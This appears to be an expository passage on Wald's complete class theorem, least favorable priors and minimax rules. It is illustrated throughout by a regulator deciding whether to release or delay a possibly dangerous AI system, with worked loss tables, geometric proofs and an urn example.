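# Least favorable priors and Wald's complete class theorem: when a minimax choice carries implicit odds

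## Minimax choices and the question of hidden odds

Minimax is a rule for choosing when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. The chooser works out the worst result each option could bring and takes the option whose worst result is least bad. The procedure requires no probabilities, so people have recommended it for decisions in which nobody can say how likely the bad outcomes are. In the 1940s Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a general theory of decisions in which minimax was central. Two of his theorems connect it, under certain conditions, to the rival approach of assigning probabilities and then taking the option with the lowest average loss. The connection bears on a dispute over whether a person who declines to state a probability has, by choosing, committed to one anyway. That dispute is older than Wald's work and has lately returned in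 arguments about artificial intelligence.

### The dispute

Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that policymakers should address the risks of AI now, even though those risks are hard to quantify. The paper opens with an imagined case in which scientists tell the head of a US agency that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm to civilians, but they cannot give a precise figure. The agency head must decide how to respond, and waiting is one of the options. Does that decision imply the estimate that the scientists could not give?

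Economists who follow Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage would say that a minimax choice carries implicit odds. Friedman thought that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Sunstein (2024) quotes this remark in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* in order to dispute it. On Friedman's view, someone who drives instead of flying, or takes a dangerous job, shows roughly how likely they think the bad outcome is, even if they never name a figure.

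The opposite view goes back to Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who argued independently in 1921 that some questions give no basis for assigning any probability. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when a chooser can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. The philosophers John Rawls and Jon Elster both recommended minimax for some such cases under the name maximin, the same rule stated for gains instead of losses. Rawls added the conditions that the chooser should care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum and that the rejected options should have outcomes one could hardly accept.

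Sunstein takes a position between the two. He grants that one can calculate subjective probabilities from regulators' decisions about AI, much as one could from how his two Labrador retrievers react to motor vehicles and mysterious noises. But he argues that both the dogs and the regulators still face objective uncertainty. He uses this point to defend maximin against the familiar objection that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. In his view, the objection assumes that choices reveal probabilities, and so takes for granted what Knight denied.

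People debating AI often confuse this question with whether stating probabilities is useful. Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, argues that it is, even for events that can happen only once, because a percentage conveys an opinion more clearly than "fairly unlikely" does. He gives his own figure of 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that no past event resembles AI extinction closely enough to supply a frequency for such an estimate, and that no theory exists from which to deduce one. They cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. They conclude that governments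 should adopt policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

This leaves open whether a government that states no number still has implicit odds. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came close to the problem by pointing out that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asking whether the policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Permitting a technology is a choice too, and it may make sense only at certain odds. Checking whether it does requires a numerical example.

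### A regulator with two options

A regulator must decide whether to release or delay an AI system without knowing whether it is dangerous or safe. These two possibilities are the *states*, the ways the world might be. In the basic theory, the choice does not affect the state, so a delay only keeps a dangerous system out of use and does not make it safer.

A *loss* is a number for how bad an act's outcome is in a given state. The regulator's losses are as follows.

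| Act | Loss if the system is dangerous | Loss if the system is safe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Delay | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The 20 stands for the benefits people go without while a safe system is held back. The unit is arbitrary. Only the ratio matters, and here releasing a dangerous system is five times as bad as holding back a safe one.

Decision makers often learn something before they act. A *decision rule* is a plan that specifies an act for each possible observation. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the example of a factory lot that is too expensive to inspect in full, so an inspector draws a sample and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on it. The regulator's equivalent would be an audit, with the plan "release if the system passes, delay if it fails". Suppose the audit passes one dangerous system in ten and fails one safe system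 in four. If the system is dangerous, the plan's expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the system is safe, it is 0.25 × 20 = 5.

That pair of numbers is the plan's *risk function*, the expected loss of a decision rule in each state. (Wald also adds the expected cost of making the observations, which the example ignores.) The two numbers can't be combined into one overall figure, because nothing so far specifies how likely each state is. The rest of the example has no audit, so a decision rule is simply an act, and its risk function is its row in the table.

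Risk functions allow some rules to be compared without any probabilities. One rule *dominates* another when it has no higher risk in any state and lower risk in at least one. In Wald's example, a statistician must use nine measurements to decide whether the mean of the underlying quantity is below zero. One rule uses the average of the measurements, and another uses their median. When the true mean is close to zero, a mistake causes no loss and the rules do equally well. Everywhere else the average has lower risk, so there is no reason to use the median for this problem.

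A rule is *admissible* when no available rule dominates it. Release and delay are both admissible, since release is better if the system is safe and delay is better if it is dangerous. A botched delay, in which the regulator keeps the system from customers but thieves copy and use it, would be inadmissible. Its loss is 100 if the system is dangerous and still 20 if it is safe, so an ordinary delay is as good in the safe state and far better in the dangerous one. Admissibility rules out the botched delay but does not help the regulator choose between release and ordinary delay.

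### Choosing with odds and without them

One way to go further is to bring in probabilities. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states, held before any observation. With two states it comes down to a single number, the probability *p* that the system is dangerous. The average loss from releasing is then 100*p*, and the average loss from delaying is 20(1 − *p*). A *Bayes rule* is a decision rule with the lowest average risk under a given prior. (The term does not refer here to Bayes's formula for updating probabilities.) Delay is a Bayes rule when

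20(1 − *p*) ≤ 100*p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 20/120 = 1/6.

A probability of 1/6 means odds of 1 to 5 that the system is dangerous. The two acts tie at exactly this probability, each with an average loss of about 16.7. At a probability of 1/10, release is better, with an average loss of 10 against 18 for delay. At 1/2, delay is better, with an average loss of 10 against 50 for release.

The threshold depends on the losses. If the loss is *L* from a wrong release and *C* from a wrong delay, delay is best when the probability of danger is at least *C*/(*L* + *C*). Suppose, purely for illustration, that the regulator used the tournament's medians as probabilities of danger. With the losses in the table, the AI experts' 3% and the forecasting specialists' 0.38% are both well below the threshold of 1/6, so release is best at either figure. If the loss from a dangerous release rises from 100 to 2,000,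 the threshold drops to just under 1%. Delay is then best at the AI experts' figure, but release is still best at the forecasting specialists' figure.

A *minimax rule* is a rule whose highest risk over the states is as low as possible. With only the two plain acts available, the regulator compares a worst case of 100 with a worst case of 20 and delays. The comparison uses no probabilities, so no forecast of danger, however low, would change it. This was much of the appeal for Wald, who considered minimax a reasonable solution when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it, which he thought happened often. He discussed Bayes rules in his book mainly because they appeared in his theorems.

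So the regulator can arrive at delay by either route. A minimax choice carries implicit odds if some prior makes it the best choice. Delay meets this test easily, because any probability of danger from 1/6 up to 1 will do. An observer who knew the loss table and assumed that the regulator was minimizing average loss could infer odds of danger of at least 1 to 5. That inference depends heavily on the assumption, because a minimax regulator would make the same decision without weighing the odds at all.

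The implied odds can be extreme. Sunstein describes a new technology that, compared with a ban, would yield $2 billion in annual net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin favors the ban, but Sunstein suggests that a regulator might reasonably reject it if a $10 million loss is not serious. He does not calculate the odds, but if those are the only two outcomes, a ban is best on average only when the probability of the bad one is at least 2,000/2,010, or about 99.5%. Few regulators would endorse odds of 200 to 1, but one could impose the ban on minimax grounds without ever calculating them. Friedman's followers would see the ban as a bet at those odds, while a follower of Knight would call the figure an artifact of a calculation that the regulator had no grounds to perform.

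Sunstein speaks of bounded uncertainty when people can place a probability within a band but can say nothing more. Suppose the regulator in the release example puts the probability of danger between 1% and 5%. Even at 5%, the average loss is 5 from releasing and 19 from delaying, and the gap is wider at lower probabilities. Minimax still leads to delay, but no prior inside the band supports it. Knight's defense is not available to this regulator, because the choice conflicts with the band the regulator gave.

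A band can also settle the choice in favor of delay. In a brief on AI risk, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers ask for more than a single probability. Its example is a die of which one has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, since one side certainly has it, and leaves room for a star up to 4/6, since only two sides certainly do not. If the regulator's evidence of danger ran over the same range, and the regulator read the two figures as limits on the probability, delay would be at least as good as release throughout, because the lower limit happens to equal the threshold. The regulator could then defend delay by its average loss without choosing a number within the range.

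### Wald's two theorems and the checks they call for

With two acts and two states, one can find a supporting prior by hand, but Wald's theorems cover decision problems in general. Under conditions that he described as rather weak, the Bayes rules form a complete class, meaning that every rule outside the class is dominated by one inside it. An admissible rule is therefore best under some prior. Under similar conditions, a minimax rule is a Bayes rule under a *least favorable prior*, the prior that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible.

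When the conditions hold, some prior makes the minimax choice best, so a person who follows minimax cannot avoid odds in this thin sense. Whether this justifies talk of hidden odds is harder to say, and the answer can differ between decisions. A reader can make the following checks, in order, on any particular minimax argument.

1. Write down the states, the acts and the losses, and find the minimax rule together with its least favorable prior.
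2. Find out whether the decision maker may leave the choice to a chance device with known probabilities. Wald's general theory allows this, but a regulator who must simply release or delay may not have the option.
3. Look at the size of the problem. Infinitely many states, or losses with no upper limit, can break the link between the choice and a prior.
4. Collect all the priors that support the choice. Delay has a whole range of them, so it yields a lower bound on the odds of danger and no exact value.
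5. Ask whether anyone believes those odds, or whether they follow only from the loss table and the wish to avoid the worst case.

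## Why a rule that cannot be improved on is best under some prior

Admissibility is defined by comparing rules state by state, without probabilities. The complete class theorem connects it to Bayes rules, which are defined using a prior. When there are finitely many states, the connection is geometric, and one can check it on graph paper for the regulator's problem.

Suppose there are finitely many states and the decision maker may use a *randomized rule*, which chooses among acts at random with known probabilities. Then every admissible rule is a Bayes rule under at least one prior. If the set of achievable risks also contains its lower edge, the Bayes rules form a complete class. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, states these results separately because only the second needs the condition on the edge. Both depend on randomization, without which a rule can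 be admissible but not best under any prior.

In *On Experiments*, van Rooyen (2025) defends the restriction to finitely many states in computer science because a digital computer manipulates a finite set of states, so finite sets can represent or closely approximate the objects of interest.

### Plotting the risks

Each rule corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its risks in each state, and these points make up the *risk set*. Here the horizontal axis shows the risk if the system is dangerous, and the vertical axis shows the risk if it is safe. Release is at (100, 0), delay is at (0, 20), and the botched delay, in which thieves copy the withheld system, is at (100, 20). Points further down or further left are better.

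Randomization fills in the space between these points. A regulator who tosses a fair coin and releases on heads has an expected loss of 50 if the system is dangerous and 10 if it is safe, which is halfway between release and delay. If the chance of releasing is *q*, the point is (100*q*, 20(1 − *q*)), which moves along the straight segment from delay to release as *q* goes from 0 to 1. Lotteries that also include the botched delay fill in the triangle with the three acts at its corners.

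The triangle is *convex*, meaning that the segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* prove that every risk set is convex when the decision maker can randomize. If the decision maker uses one rule with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ, the expected loss in every state is λ times the first rule's risk plus 1 − λ times the second's, so the mixture's point lies on the segment between theirs. The notes also show that randomizing after an observation is equivalent to a lottery, held in advance, over rules that do not randomize. With finitely many acts and observations, there are finitely many such rules, so the risk set is a polygon or its equivalent in more dimensions.

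### From an admissible rule to a prior

Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ be the risks of an admissible rule in each of *k* states. The region to the lower left of the point (*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) consists of all points whose coordinates are all strictly smaller. No available rule has its point there, because that rule would dominate the admissible one. For delay, the region consists of the points with a horizontal coordinate below 0 and a vertical coordinate below 20. The regulator's losses are never negative, but the region is only a geometric device, so it can include points that no rule could reach.

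The region and the risk set are both convex, and they have no point in common. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result about convex sets, a straight boundary runs between them. With two states the boundary is a line, and with three it is a plane. A crescent-shaped risk set could wrap around the corner of the region and leave no room for a straight boundary, which is why the proof needs convexity. In algebra, there are coefficients *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ, not all zero, such that

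*a*₁*r*₁ + … + *a*ₖ*r*ₖ ≥ *a*₁*y*₁ + … + *a*ₖ*y*ₖ

for every point *r* in the risk set and every point *y* in the region.

None of the coefficients can be negative. The region has no lower limit on *y*₁, so if *a*₁ were negative, one could choose a point where *y*₁ is negative enough for the large positive product *a*₁*y*₁ to make the right side exceed the left. For example, with coefficients of −1 and 1, the weighted sum is 20 at delay but 1,019 at the point (−1,000, 19), which belongs to the region.

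Points in the region come as close as one likes to the admissible rule's own point, so the inequality still holds with *x* in place of *y*. Now divide every coefficient by their total. The results, π₁, …, πₖ, are at least zero and add up to one, so they are a prior, and

π₁*r*₁ + … + πₖ*r*ₖ ≥ π₁*x*₁ + … + πₖ*x*ₖ.

The left side is the average risk of an arbitrary rule under this prior, and the right side is the average risk of the admissible rule. No rule has a lower average, so the admissible rule is a Bayes rule.

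In the release example, the line through release and delay is *r*₁ + 5*r*₂ = 100. The botched delay gives 100 + 5 × 20 = 200, so it lies on the upper side. Dividing the coefficients 1 and 5 by their sum gives a probability of 1/6 that the system is dangerous and 5/6 that it is safe, which is the prior at which release and delay tie. The line *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 20 also passes through delay and has the rest of the triangle above it, and its coefficients rescale to a prior of 1/2. Delay is at a corner of the triangle, so the line can tilt and still touch only that corner. The coin toss is in the middle of an edge, and the only such line through it is the edge itself, so it is best only at a prior of 1/6. At a prior of 1/2, its average loss is 30, against 10 for delay.

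### Why every other rule has a Bayes rule that dominates it

The argument so far covers only admissible rules. To show that the Bayes rules form a complete class, we must show that each non-Bayes rule is dominated by some Bayes rule.

We collect the points of the risk set that are at least as good as the given rule in every state and pick one with the smallest sum of coordinates. The rule at that point is admissible, because any rule that dominated it would also be in the collection and have a smaller sum. It is therefore a Bayes rule. It also dominates the given rule, since otherwise the two would have the same risks and the given rule would be a Bayes rule too, contrary to assumption. For the botched delay, the collection is the whole triangle, and the smallest sum is 20, at delay, which dominates the botched delay.

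This argument assumes that a smallest sum exists. Suppose that the law required a wait before any release, however short, and that longer waits increased the loss in both states. Every plan to release would then be worse than one with a shorter wait, and there would be no shortest wait. The risk set would be missing its lower edge at that end, so no admissible rule there would dominate the plans to release. Textbooks usually exclude such cases by requiring that the risk set contain its lower edge and that no risk fall below some fixed number. Chaganty shows that the second requirement can be weakened to requiring that the edge have at least one point, even if some rules have risks that fall without limit in one state while rising in another. With finitely many acts and observations, both requirements always hold.

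An example from *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* illustrates the theorem for a decision made after an observation. The decision maker sees the color of a ball drawn from one of two urns and must name the urn. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1 carries a loss of 10, and the opposite mistake carries a loss of 6. There are eight rules that do not randomize, and comparing their average risks gives the last column of the table.

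| Name urn 1 after seeing | Risk if urn 1 | Risk if urn 2 | Probability of urn 1 at which the rule is Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No color | 10 | 0 | 0 to 6/41 (about 15%) |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 6/41 to 6/11 (about 55%) |
| Blue | 8 | 2.4 | None |
| Red | 9 | 2.4 | None |
| Red or blue | 7 | 4.8 | None |
| Red or green | 2 | 3.6 | None |
| Blue or green | 1 | 3.6 | 6/11 to 12/17 (about 71%) |
| Any color | 0 | 6 | 12/17 to 1 |

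The four rules with no supporting prior are the ones that another rule dominates. "Green" is better than "blue", "red" and "red or blue" in both states. "Blue or green" matches "red or green" if the ball came from urn 2 and beats it if the ball came from urn 1. The other four rules are admissible, and for every possible prior, at least one of them is best.

### When a Bayes rule is not admissible

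In the urn problem, the Bayes rules and the admissible rules are the same. In general, the theorem guarantees only that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. A Bayes rule can be inadmissible if its prior puts zero weight on some state.

Suppose the regulator could also impose an overlong delay, with a loss of 0 if the system is dangerous and 30 if it is safe. Ordinary delay dominates it, with losses of 0 and 20. But a prior that makes danger certain gives no weight to losses in the safe state, so both delays have an average loss of 0 under that prior, and no rule does better. The overlong delay is therefore a Bayes rule even though it is dominated.

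A dominated rule cannot be Bayes under a prior that gives every state positive weight. The rule that dominates it has lower risk in at least one state and higher risk in none, so its average risk under such a prior is strictly lower. If the probability of danger is even slightly below 1, the overlong delay has higher average risk than the ordinary one.

A unique Bayes rule is also admissible, even if the prior gives some states zero probability. More generally, Wald pointed out that if all the Bayes rules under some prior have the same risk function, they are all admissible. A rule that dominated one of them would have an average risk at least as low, so it would also be a Bayes rule and have the same risk function, which contradicts its being better somewhere. In the original problem with only release and delay, delay is the unique best rule under the prior that makes danger certain, so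 it is admissible.

Wald wrote in 1950 that nobody had yet thoroughly investigated when Bayes rules are admissible. The answer matters because discarding the inadmissible Bayes rules leaves a *minimal complete class*, a complete class that stops being complete if any rule is removed. When such a class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible rules. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, characterized it for problems with finitely many decisions and finitely many distributions, which are the states.

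In the finite case, a tie-breaking procedure describes the admissible rules. It starts with all the Bayes rules under one prior, keeps those with the lowest average risk under a second prior, and continues through a finite list in which every state has positive weight under at least one prior. Any rule that survives is admissible. A rule that dominated it would do at least as well under every prior in the list, and strictly better under one that gives weight to a state where the dominating rule has lower risk, so the dominated rule would have been eliminated. Conversely, every admissible rule survives some list of this kind. For example, ordinary and overlong delay tie under a prior that makes danger certain, and a second prior that makes safety certain then eliminates overlong delay.

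If there are also only finitely many possible observations, a list with one prior is enough, because every admissible point of a risk set with flat sides is best under some prior that gives positive weight to every state. This can fail when the risk set is curved. For example, the leftmost point of a disc is admissible, since every other point is further right, but the only line tangent to the disc there is vertical, and its coefficients put all the weight on one state.

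The theorem shows that release, delay and the lotteries that combine them each minimize average loss under some prior. The proof does not require the decision maker to have had that prior, or any other, in mind. Like admissibility, the theorem does not help the regulator choose among these rules.

### From risk functions to complete classes

The theorem took about a decade to reach its general form. In the historical note to his 1950 book, Wald traced the theory to a paper he published in 1939. Statisticians then mostly treated hypothesis testing and estimation as separate subjects. Wald described both as choices of an act under a loss function, introduced risk functions, and studied minimax and Bayes rules. The 1939 theory covered only nonrandomized rules and single-stage experiments.

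In 1945 Wald connected this theory with John von Neumann's work on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The statistician chooses a decision rule, and the other player, "Nature", chooses the state. If Nature chooses at random, its probabilities form a prior, and a Bayes rule is the statistician's best reply to that prior. A least favorable prior is Nature's minimax strategy. Wald conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want to cause losses, but he argued that the game was still useful because its mathematics yields results about admissible rules and complete classes, even for people who reject the idea of a hostile opponent.

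Erich Lehmann introduced the concept of a complete class soon afterwards. His result covered tests of whether a single unknown parameter has a specified value, with one stage of observation and certain conditions on the probability distribution. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed more generally that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher in any state.

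"Essentially complete" is slightly weaker than "complete", since it allows a rule outside the class to tie with one inside it in every state. If two admissible rules have identical risk functions, an essentially complete class can leave one of them out, but a complete class must contain both, because no rule dominates either of them. By Wald's own account, another of his papers from 1947 uses "complete" for what he later called "essentially complete".

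The link with games explains how Wald could extend the theorem beyond finite problems. His 1950 proof starts from any rule and subtracts that rule's risk from the losses in each state, rather than drawing a boundary around the risk set directly. The starting rule then has zero risk in every state. The minimax rule of the altered problem must therefore have a worst-case risk of zero or less, so its original risk is no higher than the starting rule's in any state. The minimax rule is also a Bayes rule in the altered problem, by the theory of games. It remains one under the original losses, because the subtraction changes every rule's average risk by the same amount under any given prior. If the starting rule is not Bayes, their risks must differ in some state, so the minimax rule dominates it.

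The botched delay has a risk of 100 if the system is dangerous and 20 if it is safe. Subtracting these from the risks of the other rules gives release scores of 0 if the system is dangerous and −20 if it is safe, and delay scores of −100 and 0. A lottery that releases with probability 5/6 scores about −16.7 in both states, and no lottery has a lower worst score. In the original units, its risks are about 83.3 and 3.3, both lower than those of the botched delay. The lottery is a Bayes rule when the probability of danger is 1/6. It is not an attractive rule, since it releases a dangerous system five times in six, but the proof only requires a Bayes rule that dominates the starting rule.

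### The general theorem and its conditions

With infinitely many states, the prior may exist only as a limit. Wald called a rule Bayes "in the strict sense" if it has the lowest average risk under a single prior. He called it Bayes "in the wide sense" if the gap between its average risk and the lowest achievable average risk shrinks to zero along some sequence of priors. Any rule that meets the first definition also meets the second, since the sequence can repeat the same prior.

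Wald proved that, under broad assumptions, the rules that are Bayes in the wide sense form a complete class. If the set of states is also *compact*, the ordinary Bayes rules alone form a complete class. Compact means roughly that every infinite sequence of states contains a subsequence that closes in on a state in the set. A sequence of priors on a compact set likewise has a subsequence that converges to a prior, and Wald shows that any rule that is Bayes in the wide sense for that sequence is an ordinary Bayes rule under the limit. Without compactness, the probability can shift toward ever more extreme states, so that no subsequence converges to a prior.

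Both forms apply only to starting rules whose risk is bounded above across all states. Bounded losses do not ensure this, because risk in Wald's theory includes the cost of observations, and a rule may keep collecting data for a very long time.

The table lists the assumptions in plain words, with the release example beside them. Wald also sets out measurability conditions, which hold automatically when everything is finite.

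| What to check | What has to hold | Release example |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Their possible values form a list that one can number, or they have a probability density | There are none |
| Variety of states | Some numbered list of states comes as close as one likes to every state; this follows from the condition on observations | Two states |
| Losses | They have finite limits | Between 0 and 100 |
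| Acts | There are finitely many, or they form a compact set when one measures distance by differences in loss | Two acts |
| Cost of observing | It is never negative, never falls when a further stage is added, and rises without limit as observations accumulate; a given experiment has either a bounded cost or an infinite one, which marks it as impossible | No observations |
| Available rules | Mixtures and limits of available rules are also available; the decision maker can cut an experiment short and take a fixed act; each stage offers finitely many choices of what to observe, and no rule uses an impossible experiment | Holds only if the regulator may randomize |
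| Compact states (needed for ordinary Bayes rules) | The set of states is compact, and the losses change continuously from state to state, at a similar rate for all acts | Two states |

Common problems in their usual form can fail these conditions. One example in Wald's book is estimating an unknown mean that could be any number, with squared error as the loss. The possible estimates do not form a compact set, and the loss has no upper limit. Wald therefore restricted both the mean and the estimate to a finite interval. He thought this a mild restriction, because in most practical problems people can name an interval known to contain the true value.

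The condition on available rules is the one most likely to cause trouble for a regulator, but it does allow some restrictions. Wald noted that the theory generally still applies when someone caps the probability of certain errors, and he thought a cap might be desirable when one kind of mistake kills people and another only loses money. Suppose a law let the regulator randomize but capped the chance of release at 10%. Mixtures of permitted rules would still be permitted, so the theorem would hold for the rules that remain.

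The cap changes which priors support a rule. Releasing with probability 10% has risks of 10 and 18. This lottery is a Bayes rule only at a probability of danger of 1/6 without the cap, but at every probability from 0 to 1/6 with it, because a regulator who thinks the system is almost certainly safe can do no better within the law. An observer who saw the lottery but did not know about the cap would infer odds of exactly 1 to 5, even though the regulator might consider the danger negligible.

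## Finding the minimax rule and its least favorable prior

The complete class theorem leaves open which admissible rule to choose. The minimax criterion narrows that choice, and a minimax rule has a corresponding least favorable prior. One can find both together by treating the decision as a game between the regulator and Nature.

### The game against Nature

Suppose the regulator must announce a lottery between release and delay, and Nature then picks the state, knowing the lottery but not its outcome. If the regulator releases with probability *q*, the expected loss is 100*q* if the system is dangerous and 20(1 − *q*) if it is safe. Nature picks the state with the larger loss, so the regulator does best by making the two equal:

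100*q* = 20(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/6.

The expected loss is then about 16.67 in both states. Raising *q* increases the loss in the dangerous state, and lowering it increases the loss in the safe state, so no lottery has a lower worst case. The minimax rule with lotteries allowed is therefore to release with probability 1/6. This improves on always delaying, whose worst case is 20, but it releases a dangerous system one time in six.

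If Nature moves first, it sets a probability *p* that the system is dangerous, and the regulator, knowing *p*, replies with a Bayes rule. The average loss, called the Bayes risk of the prior, is the smaller of 100*p* and 20(1 − *p*). It rises from 0 at *p* = 0 to a maximum of 16.67 at *p* = 1/6, then falls to 0 at *p* = 1, so the least favorable probability of danger is 1/6. The most pessimistic prior, *p* = 1, is not the least favorable, because a regulator who is certain of danger delays and loses nothing.

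The two orders of play give the same number, 16.67. The *minimax theorem* generalizes this equality. Under certain conditions, the lowest worst-case risk of any rule equals the highest Bayes risk of any prior.

Half of the theorem needs no conditions. Take any prior and any rule. The Bayes risk of the prior is no higher than the rule's average risk under it, because the Bayes risk is the lowest average available. The rule's average risk is in turn no higher than its highest risk. Hence

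Bayes risk of any prior ≤ highest risk of any rule.

The other half, that the two sides can be equal, requires conditions. John von Neumann proved it for games in which each player has finitely many options and can randomize. A regulator who cannot randomize can get the worst case no lower than 20, which is above 16.67. The two sides can also differ when there are infinitely many options. In an example from Wald, two players each name a positive whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever lottery one player announces, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time, so the player who moves second always has the advantage.

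When the two sides are equal, Wald observed, neither player gains from learning the other's strategy. If the regulator learned that Nature was choosing danger with probability 1/6, release and delay would still have the same expected loss. If Nature learned the regulator's lottery, the expected loss would still be 16.67 in both states. Always delaying is not stable in this way, because Nature's best reply is to make every system safe, and the regulator would then prefer to release.

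In *Lecture 6*, Hult proves the theorem for finitely many states using a separating line, the same tool that produced a prior for each admissible rule. On the plot of risks, the points whose coordinates are both at most *s* form a quadrant with its corner at (*s*, *s*). A rule's highest risk is at most *s* exactly when its point lies in this quadrant. As *s* increases, the quadrant first reaches the risk set at a value *V*, which is the lowest worst-case risk. In the release example, the corner touches the edge between release and delay at (16.67, 16.67).

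As before, a line separates the inside of the quadrant from the risk set, and rescaling its coefficients gives a prior. Both coordinates of the corner are *V*, so its average risk under this prior is *V*. Every available rule lies on the far side of the line and so has an average risk of at least *V*. The prior's Bayes risk is therefore at least *V*, and by the inequality above, no prior has a Bayes risk higher than *V*. In the example, the line runs through release and delay, and its prior is 1/6.

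This proof assumes that the losses are bounded below. Wald showed that when there are infinitely many states, a least favorable prior exists under all the conditions that make the ordinary Bayes rules a complete class, including compactness of the set of states. If that set is not compact, there may be no least favorable prior.

### Checking a proposed solution

Finding a minimax rule can take ingenuity, but a candidate is easy to check. If a rule is Bayes under some prior and its highest risk across all states equals its average risk under that prior, then the rule is minimax and the prior is least favorable. Wald recommended this condition as a practical way to find minimax rules, and Hult gives a short proof.

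Let *V* be the rule's average risk under the prior, which is also its highest risk. Since the rule is Bayes, any other rule has an average risk of at least *V* under the same prior. Its highest risk can't be below its average, so the original rule is minimax. The original rule's risk never exceeds *V*, so its average under any other prior is at most *V*, and so is that prior's Bayes risk. The original prior has Bayes risk *V*, so it is least favorable.

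In the release example, the lottery that releases with probability 1/6 passes this check. When the probability of danger is 1/6, release and delay both have an average risk of 16.67, so every lottery between them is Bayes. This lottery also has a risk of 16.67 in each state, so its highest risk equals its average risk.

Plain delay fails the check. It is Bayes under the same prior, with the same average of 16.67, but its risk is 20 if the system is safe. So a rule can be Bayes under the least favorable prior without being minimax. A regulator who held a probability of 1/6 would have no reason to prefer the lottery to delay or release unless they also cared about the worst case, since all three have the same average loss.

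The check also works in reverse when the minimax theorem holds. A minimax rule's highest risk is *V*, so its average risk under a least favorable prior is at most *V*. No rule has an average below *V* under that prior, so the minimax rule's average is exactly *V*, and the rule is Bayes. Because its risk never exceeds *V*, the average can equal *V* only if the least favorable prior puts no weight on states where the risk is below *V*. This is Theorem 3.10 in Wald's book.

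A third state shows the effect. In it, the system is safe but not very useful, so delaying it costs 5 and releasing it costs nothing. The lottery delays with probability 5/6, so its risk in this state is about 4.17. Its highest risk is still 16.67, and the check shows that it is still minimax, with a least favorable prior of 1/6 on danger and 5/6 on a safe and useful system. This prior gives the third state probability zero, even if the regulator thinks that state is by far the most likely.

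The same fact narrows the search for a minimax rule. The states with positive weight must all have the same risk, so a natural first step is to look for a Bayes rule with equal risk everywhere. If there is none, the least favorable prior must give some states zero weight.

### Adding a safety test

Suppose the regulator can run a safety test before deciding. The test raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the system is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. A rule must now specify what to do with and without an alarm, so there are four nonrandomized rules.

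Following the test means delaying after an alarm and releasing otherwise. If the system is dangerous, the test misses it with probability 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the system is safe, a false alarm delays it with probability 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The table gives the risks of all four rules and their averages when the probability of danger is 4/9.

| Rule | Risk if dangerous | Risk if safe | Average when the probability of danger is 4/9 |
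|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | 100 | 0 | 44.4 |
| Always delay | 0 | 20 | 11.1 |
| Follow the test | 20 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 80 | 16 | 44.4 |

Following the test dominates doing the opposite. On the plot, the lower-left edge of the risk set now runs from delay at (0, 20) through the test rule at (20, 4) to release at (100, 0). The diagonal crosses this edge between delay and the test rule, so the minimax rule mixes those two. If the regulator follows the test with probability *w* and otherwise delays, the risks are 20*w* in the dangerous state and 4*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 − 16*w* in the safe state. The risks are equal when 36*w* = 20, so *w* = 5/9, and the risk in both states is 100/9, or about 11.11.

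The regulator can equally well hold the lottery after the test. It delays the system after any alarm and releases it with probability 5/9 if there is none. A dangerous system is then released with probability 0.2 × 5/9 = 1/9, compared with 1/6 without the test. The chance of delaying a safe system falls from 5/6 to 5/9.

Comparing the average risks at each probability of danger *p* identifies the least favorable prior. Always releasing has average risk 100*p*, following the test has 4 + 16*p*, and always delaying has 20 − 20*p*. Releasing is best up to *p* = 1/21, following the test from there to 4/9, and delaying above 4/9. The Bayes risk rises over the first two ranges and falls over the third, so it peaks at *p* = 4/9, where it is 11.11. The mixture has this same risk in both states, which confirms the solution. The least favorable probability of danger has risen from 1/6 to 4/9 although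 the loss table is the same, which matters for anyone trying to infer the regulator's odds from the choice.

### Estimating an unknown proportion

The check can also work with infinitely many states. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the proportion θ of defective items in a very large lot from a random sample of *n* items, *X* of which are defective. The state is θ, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and θ.

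A convenient family of priors to try is the *beta* family. The prior Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to θ^(*a* − 1) (1 − θ)^(*b* − 1), and a larger total *a* + *b* means a more concentrated prior. Under squared error, the Bayes rule is the average value of θ given the data, which for this prior is

(*X* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*).

The estimate is what the statistician would get by adding *a* imaginary defective items and *b* imaginary sound ones to the sample. Its risk is its variance plus the square of its bias:

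[*n*θ(1 − θ) + (*a* − (*a* + *b*)θ)²] / (*n* + *a* + *b*)².

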